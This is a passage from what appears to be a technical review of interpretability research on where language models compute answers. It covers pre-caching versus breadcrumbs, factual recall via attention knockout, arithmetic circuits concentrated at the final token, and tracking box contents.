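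Some of the difference may come from the order of inputs in the models' training. Abhinandan and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B both the image and the question twice. It scored 37.4% when the image came first in each pair, as in its training, and 35.4% when the question came first.

Repeating a whole prompt gets around the causal mask, since every token in the second copy can draw on all of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven commercial and open models that answered without written reasoning. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly reduced it in none, at a lenient threshold for significance (p < 0.1). Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. When the models did reason in writing, repetition made little difference, with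 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often restate the prompt when they begin to reason. The effect also seems to depend on which part of the prompt is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets.

One test gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite a list of 50 names and asked for the 25th. The model was right 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. A model could number the names as it processes them, since a name's place in the list depends only on earlier text. The low score suggests that this model did not, or that its numbering was not usable at the final token. A running count does little to help predict the next name on a list, so training may have done little to teach the model to keep one.

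### What training rewards

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, which measures how poorly the model predicted each next token. It may seem that this would only ever teach a position to predict its own next token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show why it can teach more. A transformer uses the same weights θ at every position, but one can imagine a separate copy θ<sub>i</sub> for each position *i*. If ℓ<sub>j</sub> is the loss at position *j*, the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

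$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The gradient terms with *j* = *i* improve each position's prediction of its own next token. Because later positions attend to earlier states, there are also terms with *j* > *i*, which change the computation at position *i* to lower the loss at a later position *j*. Training therefore rewards early preparation, although in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the part of the gradient from each position's own prediction was larger throughout training than the part from later positions.

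Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an earlier state might contain something useful for later. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with a later prediction, even though it does not help with the current one. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to be useful at later positions. For instance, recognising the Eiffel Tower as a landmark helps the model predict that "is located" may follow, and also helps it predict "Paris" several words later.

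To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by removing the terms with *j* > *i*. Later positions in such a model can still attend to earlier states, but training doesn't shape those states to improve later predictions. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. The larger the gap, the more good predictions depend on pre-caching rather than on breadcrumbs alone.

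### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should pay off. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. It must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to copy the current number. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer that first gathers the ten numbers has only one layer left, which can hardly compute ten sines at once. It is more efficient to compute each number's sine at its own position, even though it is of no use there, and let later positions add up the results.

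| Probability *p* that the switch is on | Loss of the ordinary model | Loss of the myopic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |

Dividing the losses by *p* makes the rows comparable. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing about the sums, while the ordinary models learned them well. Linear probes confirmed the method. After the first layer, the state at each position contained the sine of its own number but not of earlier ones. After the second layer, it also contained information about the earlier sines.

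The row for *p* = 0.01 shows that a transformer can learn to compute values in advance that it will usually not use. The chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%, yet the ordinary model still computed the sines. However, this task was designed to make advance computation easy and any alternative very difficult, and ordinary text may rarely combine these conditions.

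### Small gaps in ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 64-token stretches of text. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a third model that could not draw on earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text without any training signal to prepare for later tokens. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a sequence, since it could devote all of its computation to the next token, but it fell behind as the text grew longer.

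A further test measured how much worse the ordinary model predicts the next token because it also computes information for later ones. Wu and colleagues trained another model to predict only the next token, using earlier states from the ordinary model. If the ordinary model devoted much of its capacity to preparing for later tokens, the second model should have had a much lower loss. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

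In the Pythia models, the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, where Wu and colleagues no longer considered it negligible. They continued training ordinary models, either myopically or in the ordinary way, rather than training new ones from scratch. Some of the gap could therefore arise because the myopically trained models had to unlearn methods that relied on pre-caching, and a larger model may have more of these to unlearn. The trend is suggestive, but we can't infer from it how large the gap would be in a big model trained myopically from the start.

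How much preparation matters also depends on the kind of text. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 design on multiplication alone. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model got 99% of the products right and the myopic one 26%. A product depends on many small calculations, and the model can do some of them before it has to write the digits that depend on them. Here a small loss of preparation can make the answer wrong, even though it would barely change an average over ordinary text.

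### Other sources of early information

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds "circuit sharing" to explain cases that pre-caching and breadcrumbs do not cover. Because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, a feature that training develops for one position may also appear at others where it has no use. The paper splits the gradient into three parts relative to a chosen state. The direct part acts through that state on the prediction of its own next token, the pre-cached part acts through it on predictions of later tokens, and the shared part does not pass through it.

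They applied this split to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes can recover the board from the model's states, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. They recovered these irrelevant squares less accurately than the relevant ones, but better than chance. The direct part made no measurable contribution to the features for the irrelevant squares, the pre-cached part made a small positive one, and the shared part made a larger one. Information in a state can therefore be a side effect of what the same weights do elsewhere, rather than preparation for anything.

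Rofin and colleagues also found a much larger myopia gap than the one in GPT-2. In tiny models trained on simple children's stories, the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. The gap may be larger partly because their myopic training was stricter. In the version that Wu and colleagues used, later losses could still train the weights that extract information from earlier states. Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal as well, so their models had much less opportunity to learn what to pass from one position to another. The two gaps are therefore not directly comparable, and the larger one doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that small models do little pre-caching. Simple grammatical features, such as a word's part of speech, were about as easy to decode from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones.

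Retraining a large model this way takes a lot of compute, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B they instead removed one feature at a time from a state and compared the effect on the next prediction with the total effect on later ones. Features that affected almost only the next prediction, or almost only later ones, were more likely than others to involve code or other formal text.

Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear readout to predict words up to five tokens further ahead. If pre-caching were the main reason that future words are decodable, this readout should rely most on the features that act on later tokens, but it relied on them less than on the others. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence that a future word can be decodable without the model having prepared for it, but weaker evidence about how much preparation takes place. A model could store information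 for later use, such as the contents of a box, without making any future word easier to decode.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that the computation before the output relates mainly to the next few tokens. A path-finding task was a partial exception. The states before the output held more information about the second intermediate step of the path than about the first, probably because the second was easier to determine from the prompt.

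Gemma 2 2B is no larger than the biggest Pythia model that Wu and colleagues tested, so none of this measures the myopia gap in a large model. Larger models do sometimes choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, but this may not be pre-caching in the strict sense. The rhyme affects which words fit earlier in the line, so choosing it early can improve the next prediction as well as the last. But none of the words in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" depends on the answer being "Paris", so computing the answer early wouldn't help the model predict them.

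## How do facts and sums come together at the final token?

Experiments on factual recall show what information a model gathers at the name of a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, what information reaches the final prompt token, and in which layers this happens. Arithmetic is a stricter test, because in a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", the tokens before the final "=" already determine the answer.

### Recalling a single fact

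Geva and colleagues traced factual recall in the largest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the remaining words express the relation. The models completed all of these prompts correctly, so the results cover only successful recall.

The last token of the subject is the first position that can draw on the whole name. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens there after each layer, took the 50 highest-scoring words and counted how many also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above that at the other positions they checked, including the final prompt token. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The listed words are associations,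 and some are wrong. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contained "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Feedforward blocks in the early layers supply most of these words. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early blocks at this position reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling ten layers of attention reduced it by less than 30%.

Geva and colleagues then used attention knockout to find when the information moves. For each layer, they blocked the final position from attending to the subject in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J). In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the non-subject positions instead cut it by 35% to 45%, and did so in earlier layers, whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence. The final position therefore seems to have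 information about the question, such as that the answer should be an owner, before it receives information about Beats Music.

Attention selects one association, such as "Apple", from the many at the subject as it moves information to the final position, rather than simply copying the leading word there. Geva and colleagues decoded what attention added to the final position at each layer of GPT-2. In 68.2% of prompts, the top word in at least one of these updates was the answer. In the same layers, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's last token, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000. This average can hide cases where the answer ranked much higher, as "Paris" did at "Tower" in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

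This step depended on both kinds of input. The 68.2% fell to 30.2% when the final position could not attend to the subject, and to 31.5% when it could not attend to the non-subject positions. Because blocking attention does not affect information that moved earlier, these figures may understate how much the answer depends on the subject.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated parts of this work on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They report that in Qwen models the early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than the feedforward blocks do, but their test results conflict on this. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, disabling the most important attention layer reduced the measured effect by 8%, while disabling the most important feedforward layer reduced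 it by 84%. They attribute the small attention effect to information taking other routes around a single layer, and a broader knockout supported their view. Because they focused on the subject's last token from the start, the study is mostly evidence about which components matter there, and less about whether other positions matter.

### Questions with several answers

A model asked to list three cities in China might write Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Because of the causal mask, the state at "China" is the same when the model writes each city. Whatever makes the second answer differ from the first must come from later positions.

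In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied such lists in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a country's cities, an artist's songs and an actor's films. They kept only the lists with three correct answers, which left about 70% of the countries but only 10% to 15% of the artists and actors. At the last token before each answer, they decoded the outputs of attention and of the feedforward blocks separately.

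In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the score of the subject, "China", at the last token. The feedforward blocks in those layers then raised the scores of all three cities, including any the model had already written. From about layer 28, attention lowered the scores of the earlier answers, and the feedforward blocks strengthened this effect. At each step, then, the model retrieves all the candidates again at the newest token and suppresses the ones it has already written.

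In GPT-2, attention usually supplied the answer itself, but in Yan and Jia's experiments it promoted the answers only slightly, and mostly for cities. The two studies used different models and different kinds of facts, either of which could explain the difference. If the feedforward blocks at the last token produce the candidates, even more of the recall happens at the end of the prompt than Geva and colleagues found.

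Earlier answers also help with later ones. When Yan and Jia blocked the last token from attending to the answers already written, the feedforward blocks gave less support to the remaining answers. But when they blocked the last token from attending to itself, the feedforward blocks in the final layers raised the answers' scores more than usual, apparently compensating for the loss. Blocking a route can therefore make it look less important than it normally is.

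### The same route without attention

Mamba models carry information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) adapts attention knockout to them by rewriting a Mamba layer as a matrix. Each entry gives the influence of one earlier token on one later token, and setting an entry to zero removes that influence.

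The experiment used 672 facts that every model in the main comparison recalled correctly. Removing the subject's influence on the final token in layers somewhat past the middle clearly lowered the probability of the answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. Further tests on Llama 3 and Mistral gave the same result. The late transfer of information from the subject to the final token is therefore not specific to attention.

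The timing of the relation varied more across models. GPT-2 depended on the relation tokens in its very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. The order that Geva and colleagues found, with the relation arriving first, may be specific to transformers.

When Endy and colleagues removed the final token's influence on itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, regardless of how likely the answer had been before. This result remains unexplained. A knockout can apparently put a model into a condition that does not occur in normal use, so a change in probability after a knockout does not always mean that the blocked route carried the relevant information.

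### Where the result of a calculation becomes readable

Llama-3-8B represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" has four positions. At "68", the text already determines that the result is 158, and the causal mask allows the model to compute it there.

To test where a model forms the result of a calculation, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, trained a linear probe for each layer and position to pick the result from 1,000 possible numbers. Only the probes at the equals sign reached high accuracy, and only from layer 16 of 32. The state at "68", the token just before the equals sign, might contain the result in a form that a linear probe cannot read, but the two positions differ greatly even though they have the same information available.

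They also used activation patching to find the components that matter at each position. The first feedforward block mattered most at the numbers and the operator. A few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, each copied information from one of these positions to the final one. The feedforward blocks in the middle and late layers then wrote the result there. When they replaced the output of every other component with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

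These later blocks seem to subtract by adding up many small contributions rather than by following a procedure. About 200 neurons per layer were enough, and most of them responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. The correct result, 158, gets a small increase from each of many such neurons, so it ends up with the highest score. This suggests that the result emerges gradually over the later layers.

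*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) tracked the prediction at the final token of GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model with 44 layers. The model received prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", and the logit lens was applied after every attention and feedforward step. When the numbers and the result were all below 100, the correct sum first appeared at about layer 26 and ranked first from around layers 32 to 34. For larger sums, it appeared around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply only in the last layer.

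The logit lens showed the numbers earlier, directly after attention steps. At some layer, the first number was the top word in 49% of prompts and the second number in 45%. The plus sign became visible at layer 37, but the model must have begun using the operator at the final token more than 20 layers earlier. When Baeumel and colleagues replaced the attention output at layer 14 with the one from a matching subtraction prompt, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%.

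### The "All for One" circuit

These experiments show where the result appears. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of the computation at other positions the model can do without. Its main example is Llama-3-8B adding three numbers and giving the answer as a single token, without written working. The paper uses two methods to restrict the model's computation.

The first, context-aware mean ablation, makes each position "wait" for a number of layers without receiving specific information from other positions. It replaces the state at position *t* after the waiting layers with an average:

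$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L_{\text{wait}})} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}' \sim P(\mathbf{x} \mid x_t)}\big[m(\mathbf{x}', t, L_{\text{wait}})\big]$$

Here $m(\mathbf{x}', t, L_{\text{wait}})$ is the model's state at position *t* after $L_{\text{wait}}$ layers for input $\mathbf{x}'$. The average is over prompts of the same form that have the same token at position *t* but different numbers elsewhere. Averaging keeps what these prompts share, such as the fact that the task is addition, and removes information about the numbers at other positions.

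The second method, attention-based peeking, edits the attention mask in the layers after the waiting period. In each of these layers, a position can attend either to everything before it or only to itself. Every position can also attend to a special token at the start of the text, because the model fails without it.

Take the invented prompt "21 + 34 + 12 =". Numbering the 32 layers from 0, the stripped-down model processes it in three stages.

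1. **Waiting, layers 0 to 14.** The state at "34" becomes an average over prompts with many different first numbers. It can represent 34 as the second number in a sum, but it has no information about 21, so it cannot contain the partial sum 55. The state at "12" likewise has no information about 21 or 34. At the final token, a space after the equals sign, the average runs over all three numbers, so the state represents at most that the answer to a three-number sum comes next.
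2. **Transfer, layers 15 and 16.** The final token attends to the whole prompt and receives information about 21, 34 and 12. The other positions attend only to themselves, so 55 still cannot form at "34".
3. **Computing, layers 17 to 31.** The final token attends only to itself and the opening token. It has to produce 67 from what it received in two layers. In the logit lens, the correct answer is regularly among the top three words from about layer 24.

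Mamidanna and colleagues measure success by faithfulness, the share of the full model's correct answers that the stripped-down model also gets right. Faithfulness was 0.995 for three-number addition, but performance collapsed with one more waiting layer or with only one transfer layer. They call the result the "All-for-One" subgraph because all positions serve the last one.

Even in the two transfer layers, few attention heads are needed. The circuit still had an accuracy of 95.5% after the 59 least important of their 64 heads were removed. Of the five remaining heads, one attended mainly to the first number, one to the second and one to the third.

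Mamidanna and colleagues then applied the same circuit, with the same layers, to other calculations and to the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

| Calculation | Accuracy of the full Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness in Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.967 |
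| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.779 |

The low figure for A − B + C in Llama-3-8B is probably weak evidence about the circuit, because the full model rarely answers these prompts correctly either. The circuit does have a real weakness on multiplication, where the full model answers 94% of prompts correctly and the circuit fails on more than a quarter of the ones the model gets right. The circuit may need more transfer layers, or the model may compute part of the answer at other positions. The faithfulness figures don't show which explanation is right.

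Oddly, the circuit does worse on two numbers than on three. With two numbers, faithfulness rose from 0.854 to 1.000 when the prompt was "The sum of A and B is" instead of an equation.

The circuit failed in other formats. On short word problems about cookies, faithfulness was 0.005 for addition and 0.020 for subtraction, and on Python code it was 0.001 and 0.020. The full model answered over 99% of these prompts correctly. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs further components to interpret stories and code. The model may also move information about the numbers to other tokens early. In "John has 21 cookies", the state at "cookies" might receive information about the number before layer 15, and the averaging would erase it there.

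Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, fit the pattern less well. Their best circuits needed seven or eight transfer layers after a nine-layer wait, and faithfulness on two-number addition was only 0.62 and 0.65.

### Is the work at other positions absent, or only unnecessary?

Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that meaningful computation occurs only at the last token, but their result shows only that a stripped-down version of the model can give the right answers without a partial sum at "34". The full model might still compute 55 there and never use it. It might even use that sum, if it can also compute the answer at the final token from the three separate numbers when the sum is missing.

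The paper describes the circuit as both necessary and sufficient. Its main test of necessity concerns the transfer layers. Mamidanna and colleagues ran the full Llama-3-8B and blocked the final token from attending to the rest of the prompt in one layer at a time. Performance dropped substantially on every task when they blocked layer 15, and on all but two tasks when they blocked layer 16. The final token therefore depends on information that arrives in these layers, but the test does not show whether that information is the original numbers or partial results.

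In the same test, blocking layer 13 also hurt the full model on A − B − C and A − B + C. In the stripped-down model, layer 13 falls in the waiting period, when the final token receives nothing specific, yet faithfulness on A − B − C was still 0.995. So the full model relies on a transfer that the stripped-down model doesn't need, and the two seem to reach the answer somewhat differently, at least on this task. Mamidanna and colleagues leave this for future work.

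Repeating the head-removal test on the full model gives better evidence. On three-number addition, the model kept 98.8% accuracy without 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16. The five heads that mattered were the same as in the circuit, and their attention patterns were very similar, with separate heads for the three numbers. If the model relied on a partial sum at "34", it would have little reason to retrieve the first number separately. This makes it less likely that the full model relies on partial sums at earlier positions, although a head that attends to "34" could be retrieving the partial sum, 55.

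A more direct test would probe for 55 at "34" in the full model. Nikankin and colleagues probed every position, but only in calculations with two numbers and only for the final result. The test would need a control, because a linear probe can add two numbers by itself if the state contains both.

Partial results do appear in some models. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) examined 4,401 prompts such as "2 + 3 * 3 =" that Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly. In 63.6% of them, the partial result (here 9) became the top word in the logit lens at some layer between 16 and 27. They do not specify the token position. If it was the final token, the model computes in steps at a single position, which would fit the account of Mamidanna and colleagues. Some of the matches may also be numbers copied from the prompt,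 since the prompts used only single digits and a partial result such as 1 × 3 equals a number already there.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tries to rule out copying. It uses word problems with the answer *a* + *b* − *c* to study a model that runs the same layers several times. In one problem, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. Before the answer began, the partial sum *a* + *b* was not readable. Just after it began, a readout recovered the sum's remainder after division by 10 in one study and by 5 in another. Its accuracy exceeded what copied inputs could explain by 0.21 and 0.22, respectively. This would place the partial sum even later than the end of the prompt. The evidence is tentative, because the first study missed the threshold it had set in advance, and the threshold for the second was chosen afterwards. All the problems required *a* + *b*, so a general tendency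 to represent sums would produce the same result. A follow-up that changed the first step to subtraction relied on an intervention that later failed a control test.

Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the computation happens late because of how models are trained. Since every position has to predict its own next token, the model may have no capacity left for partial results. But training also rewards work that helps later positions, and the number of layers left at the final token may matter more. In the ten-sines task of Wu and colleagues, there were too few layers left, and computing in advance helped. In Llama-3-8B, 15 layers remain after the transfer, which is apparently enough for a short sum. Longer calculations might be different, and so might questions that chain two facts, since earlier studies found that their intermediate answers formed before the final position.

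### Comparing token types in document images

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, compared token positions on a different kind of task. They tested three models that accept images on yes-or-no questions about documents, charts, words and simple shapes, such as "Is the red boxed region a title?" Half of the correct answers were yes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. At each layer, they trained one probe on the state at the last token and others on the average state over the image tokens, over the text tokens and over all tokens.

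In most cases, the last token gave the highest accuracy. Its accuracy started low and rose steeply in the later layers. The text tokens often gave higher accuracy in the early layers, but their accuracy declined towards the final layers. Accuracy from the image tokens stayed close to 50% in most models and tasks.

The image tokens may still contain the relevant information despite this last result. The image came before the question, so the shared-prefix limit applies. If yes and no are equally likely for a given image, a probe on the image tokens cannot beat chance, even if their states represent the image perfectly. Kawasaki and colleagues mention this order as a possible explanation. They also point out that averaging over many image tokens may dilute information about a small region. The same concern applies to the text tokens, so the comparison favours the last token, whose state is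 not averaged with others.

Even at the last token, the model did not always give the answer that a probe could read there. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best probe identified document parts with 92.9% accuracy, while the model's own replies were right 66.5% of the time. Probes often worked best on an intermediate layer.

The comparison is uneven because the probe learned from 100,000 labelled examples and the model had only the prompt. When Kawasaki and colleagues also trained all of the model's layers on the tasks, its accuracy on colours and shapes rose from 68% to 92%, and the gap to the probe shrank from 25 points to 4. Much of the original gap on that task was therefore due to the model's lack of training on it. On the word-recognition task, where the model had to check the exact spelling of a word in an image, a 16-point gap remained after training.

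## Does a model keep a running answer while it reads?

Many prompts describe a situation that changes, such as a story in which people carry objects from room to room. A model could update its picture of the situation after every event. Or it could store information about each event at that event's tokens and gather what is relevant once the question is clear. The ceiling on the seven-box prompt does not show which method a model uses, because it applies only to the answer.

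### Seven boxes and a hundred objects

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests both hypotheses on prompts that list the contents of seven boxes and then change them. In one example, Box 0 starts with an apple, Box 1 with a peach, and Box 2 with a clock and a jar. Then a watch goes into Box 1, the jar leaves Box 2, and the apple moves from Box 0 to Box 1. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", so the model should list the peach, the watch and the apple. Most of the results come from CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model with extra training on code, and the researchers ran checks on Llama-3.1-70B.

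Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the state at the final "the", with a separate probe for each of the 100 possible objects. A global probe predicts which box contains its object, or that the object is absent. A local probe predicts only whether its object is in the queried box. Most objects are missing from any one prompt and easy to classify as absent, so the main accuracy figures cover only the objects mentioned in the prompt.

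The global probes stayed below 0.3 at every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes came close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). A third set, the mention probes, accurately predicted whether an object had appeared in the prompt. The final state therefore contains information about which objects the text mentioned, but apparently little about which box each one is in.

Comparing the local probes with a chance level of 0.5 makes them look better than they are. Each prompt mentions at least seven objects and a box contains at most three, so a probe that always answered "no" would also be right most of the time. Two other measures avoid this problem. The local probes identified 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually there. With 100 possible objects, guessing would do far worse, so the final token does hold much of the answer.

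Tang and colleagues also tested whether, at the final token, the model applies the operations one after another across the layers. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable at earlier layers than its final contents. The researchers found no consistent difference in layer. Probes for the earlier contents worked less well but at about the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the operations in parallel.

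### Could the state be spread over many tokens?

Probing the final token is a poor test of whether a model keeps track of all seven boxes as it reads. By then the prompt has named one box, so even a model that had tracked all seven would need only that box's contents there. It could store each box's contents at the latest mention of that box instead. The global probes would then fail even though the model had an up-to-date record of every box.

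To check this, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box number in each operation to read what that box contained so far. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 51% and 15%. Even at the box number in the final question, CodeLlama's figures were only 36% and 9%, so the model seems to gather most of the information at the last one or two tokens. Probes at the full stop after the last operation also did worse than probes at "the".

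These checks have two limitations. First, the box-number probes read only the last layer, which Tang and colleagues chose because the final token was most readable near there. In the middle of a text, the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, so a list of contents might be readable only in earlier layers. Second, the probes ran on prompts without worked examples, on which the models do poorly. Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents of a box in 29% of cases after one relevant operation, but in 91% when the prompt began with two worked examples. A model that does the task well might keep more of a running state.

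Linear probes can also miss information that is present. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* shows this for the last digit of a number in a maths word problem, read at the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-7B. A probe that compared prompts differing only in this digit recovered it 85% of the time on average. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, recovered it 13% to 27% of the time, where chance is 10%. But ordinary probes recovered the numbers almost perfectly when all the prompts had the same form. The boxes prompts also share a fixed form, so the probes are less likely to have missed a running list entirely.

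Reading many positions at once has the opposite problem. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, gave Qwen2.5-7B stories about four people, three objects and six rooms, and tried to recover each object's location after every sentence from the model's states at the sentence ends. A linear probe on one state at a time was right 42% of the time. A decoder that tracked the people and the objects' holders from sentence to sentence, with a built-in rule that an object moves with its holder, was right 98.1% of the time.

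But the same decoder reached 98.5% when Liu gave it only the input embeddings of each sentence, the vectors that represent the words before any layer processes them. The decoder can evidently do the tracking itself. Any text is in a sense a state spread over many tokens, since a later reader can combine the events it describes. Only an intervention can show whether the model had already combined those events before the question.

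### How a model handles a removal

Interventions by Tang and colleagues support the view that the model gathers information at the end of the prompt. When the question asks what is in a box, attention heads at the box number in the question attend to an earlier mention of that number and pick up its place in the order of the text. Heads at the final token receive this position, and heads in later layers use it to attend to the object and copy it. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) likewise finds that the state at the last prompt token identifies facts by their order of mention.

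Removals are harder to handle this way, because the sentence that placed the object in the box is still in the prompt. Tang and colleagues found a "remove tag", a signal that an object has been removed, at both the object's name and the box number in the sentence that removes it. When they erased the tag at the object's name in early layers, the model listed the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no effect, although probes could read it there. The tag the model uses therefore seems to mark the object as gone from everywhere, not just from one box.

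This causes no errors in the original prompts, where each object occurs in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors in three other situations, and wrote 300 prompts for each.

| Situation | Example | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly left out, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removal names a box without the object | The hat is in Box 3, the prompt removes it from Box 0 and asks about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
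| Two boxes contain the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill, the prompt removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The object returns | The peach leaves Box 1, goes into Box 0, and the prompt asks about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

In failures where the removal named the wrong box or two boxes held the same object, erasing the tag restored the missing object 59% to 74% of the time. This is good evidence that the tag causes many of these errors. A model that kept an up-to-date list of each box's contents should not make them, although the wrong-box prompts are odd enough that a person might also conclude that the hat is gone.

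The larger model almost never failed when an object returned, so it cannot rely only on a global tag. Tang and colleagues also found that removing an object from the queried box lowered the object's rank more than removing it from another box did. The models therefore take some account of the box, but often too little to prevent the error.

### The letters of a word

The last letter of a word is a simpler case than the contents of a box, because the word alone determines it. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (*Character Information in Language Models*, 2026) compared what 16 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, represent about a word with and without a question. One prompt was 'The last letter of the word "cat" is', and another was a neutral sentence that only mentioned the word. They trained linear probes at the word's tokens and at the final token, and tested them on new words. They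 then measured how far each probe's accuracy exceeded that of a predictor using only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

In the neutral sentence, the word's tokens contained information about its first, last and most frequent letters in all 16 models. For the last letter, probe accuracy was 31 points above the baseline, and 73% of this advantage was already present in the token embedding. The model has this information whatever question is in the prompt, and getting it takes little processing.

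The results for word length were different. With three worked examples before the question, word length was readable at the final token 38 points above the baseline. At the word itself, in the neutral sentence, it was readable only 2 points above the baseline. The model could in principle work out the length at the word, but the length became clearly readable only after the question.

Asking the question also made letters more readable at the final token, and this effect grew with model size, but only in the later half of the layers. The information at the word did not reliably grow with model size. In Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy for the last letter was 26 points above the baseline at the final token and 31 points above it at the word. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it was 43 points above the baseline at the final token and 34 at the word.

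About 70% of the question's effect on the last letter appeared only when the question asked for the last letter. Asking about a different property of the word's spelling contributed 8%. The late signal is therefore mostly a response to the specific question, but Acharya and colleagues cannot tell what produces it. The later layers might compute something new, combine information from a word's several tokens, or convert existing information into a form that a linear probe can read more easily.

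Acharya and colleagues also tested whether a question placed before the word changes what the model represents at the word. The last letter was more readable at the word after a question than in the neutral sentence in all 16 models, by 6 points on average, but the other words before "cat" also differed between the two prompts. In a follow-up, they compared the question-first prompt with 'In the word "cat", the last letter is', where the question comes after the word. The advantage shrank to 2 points and appeared in only 11 models. Changing "The word" to "In the word", with no question before "cat", had moved accuracy by 4 points.

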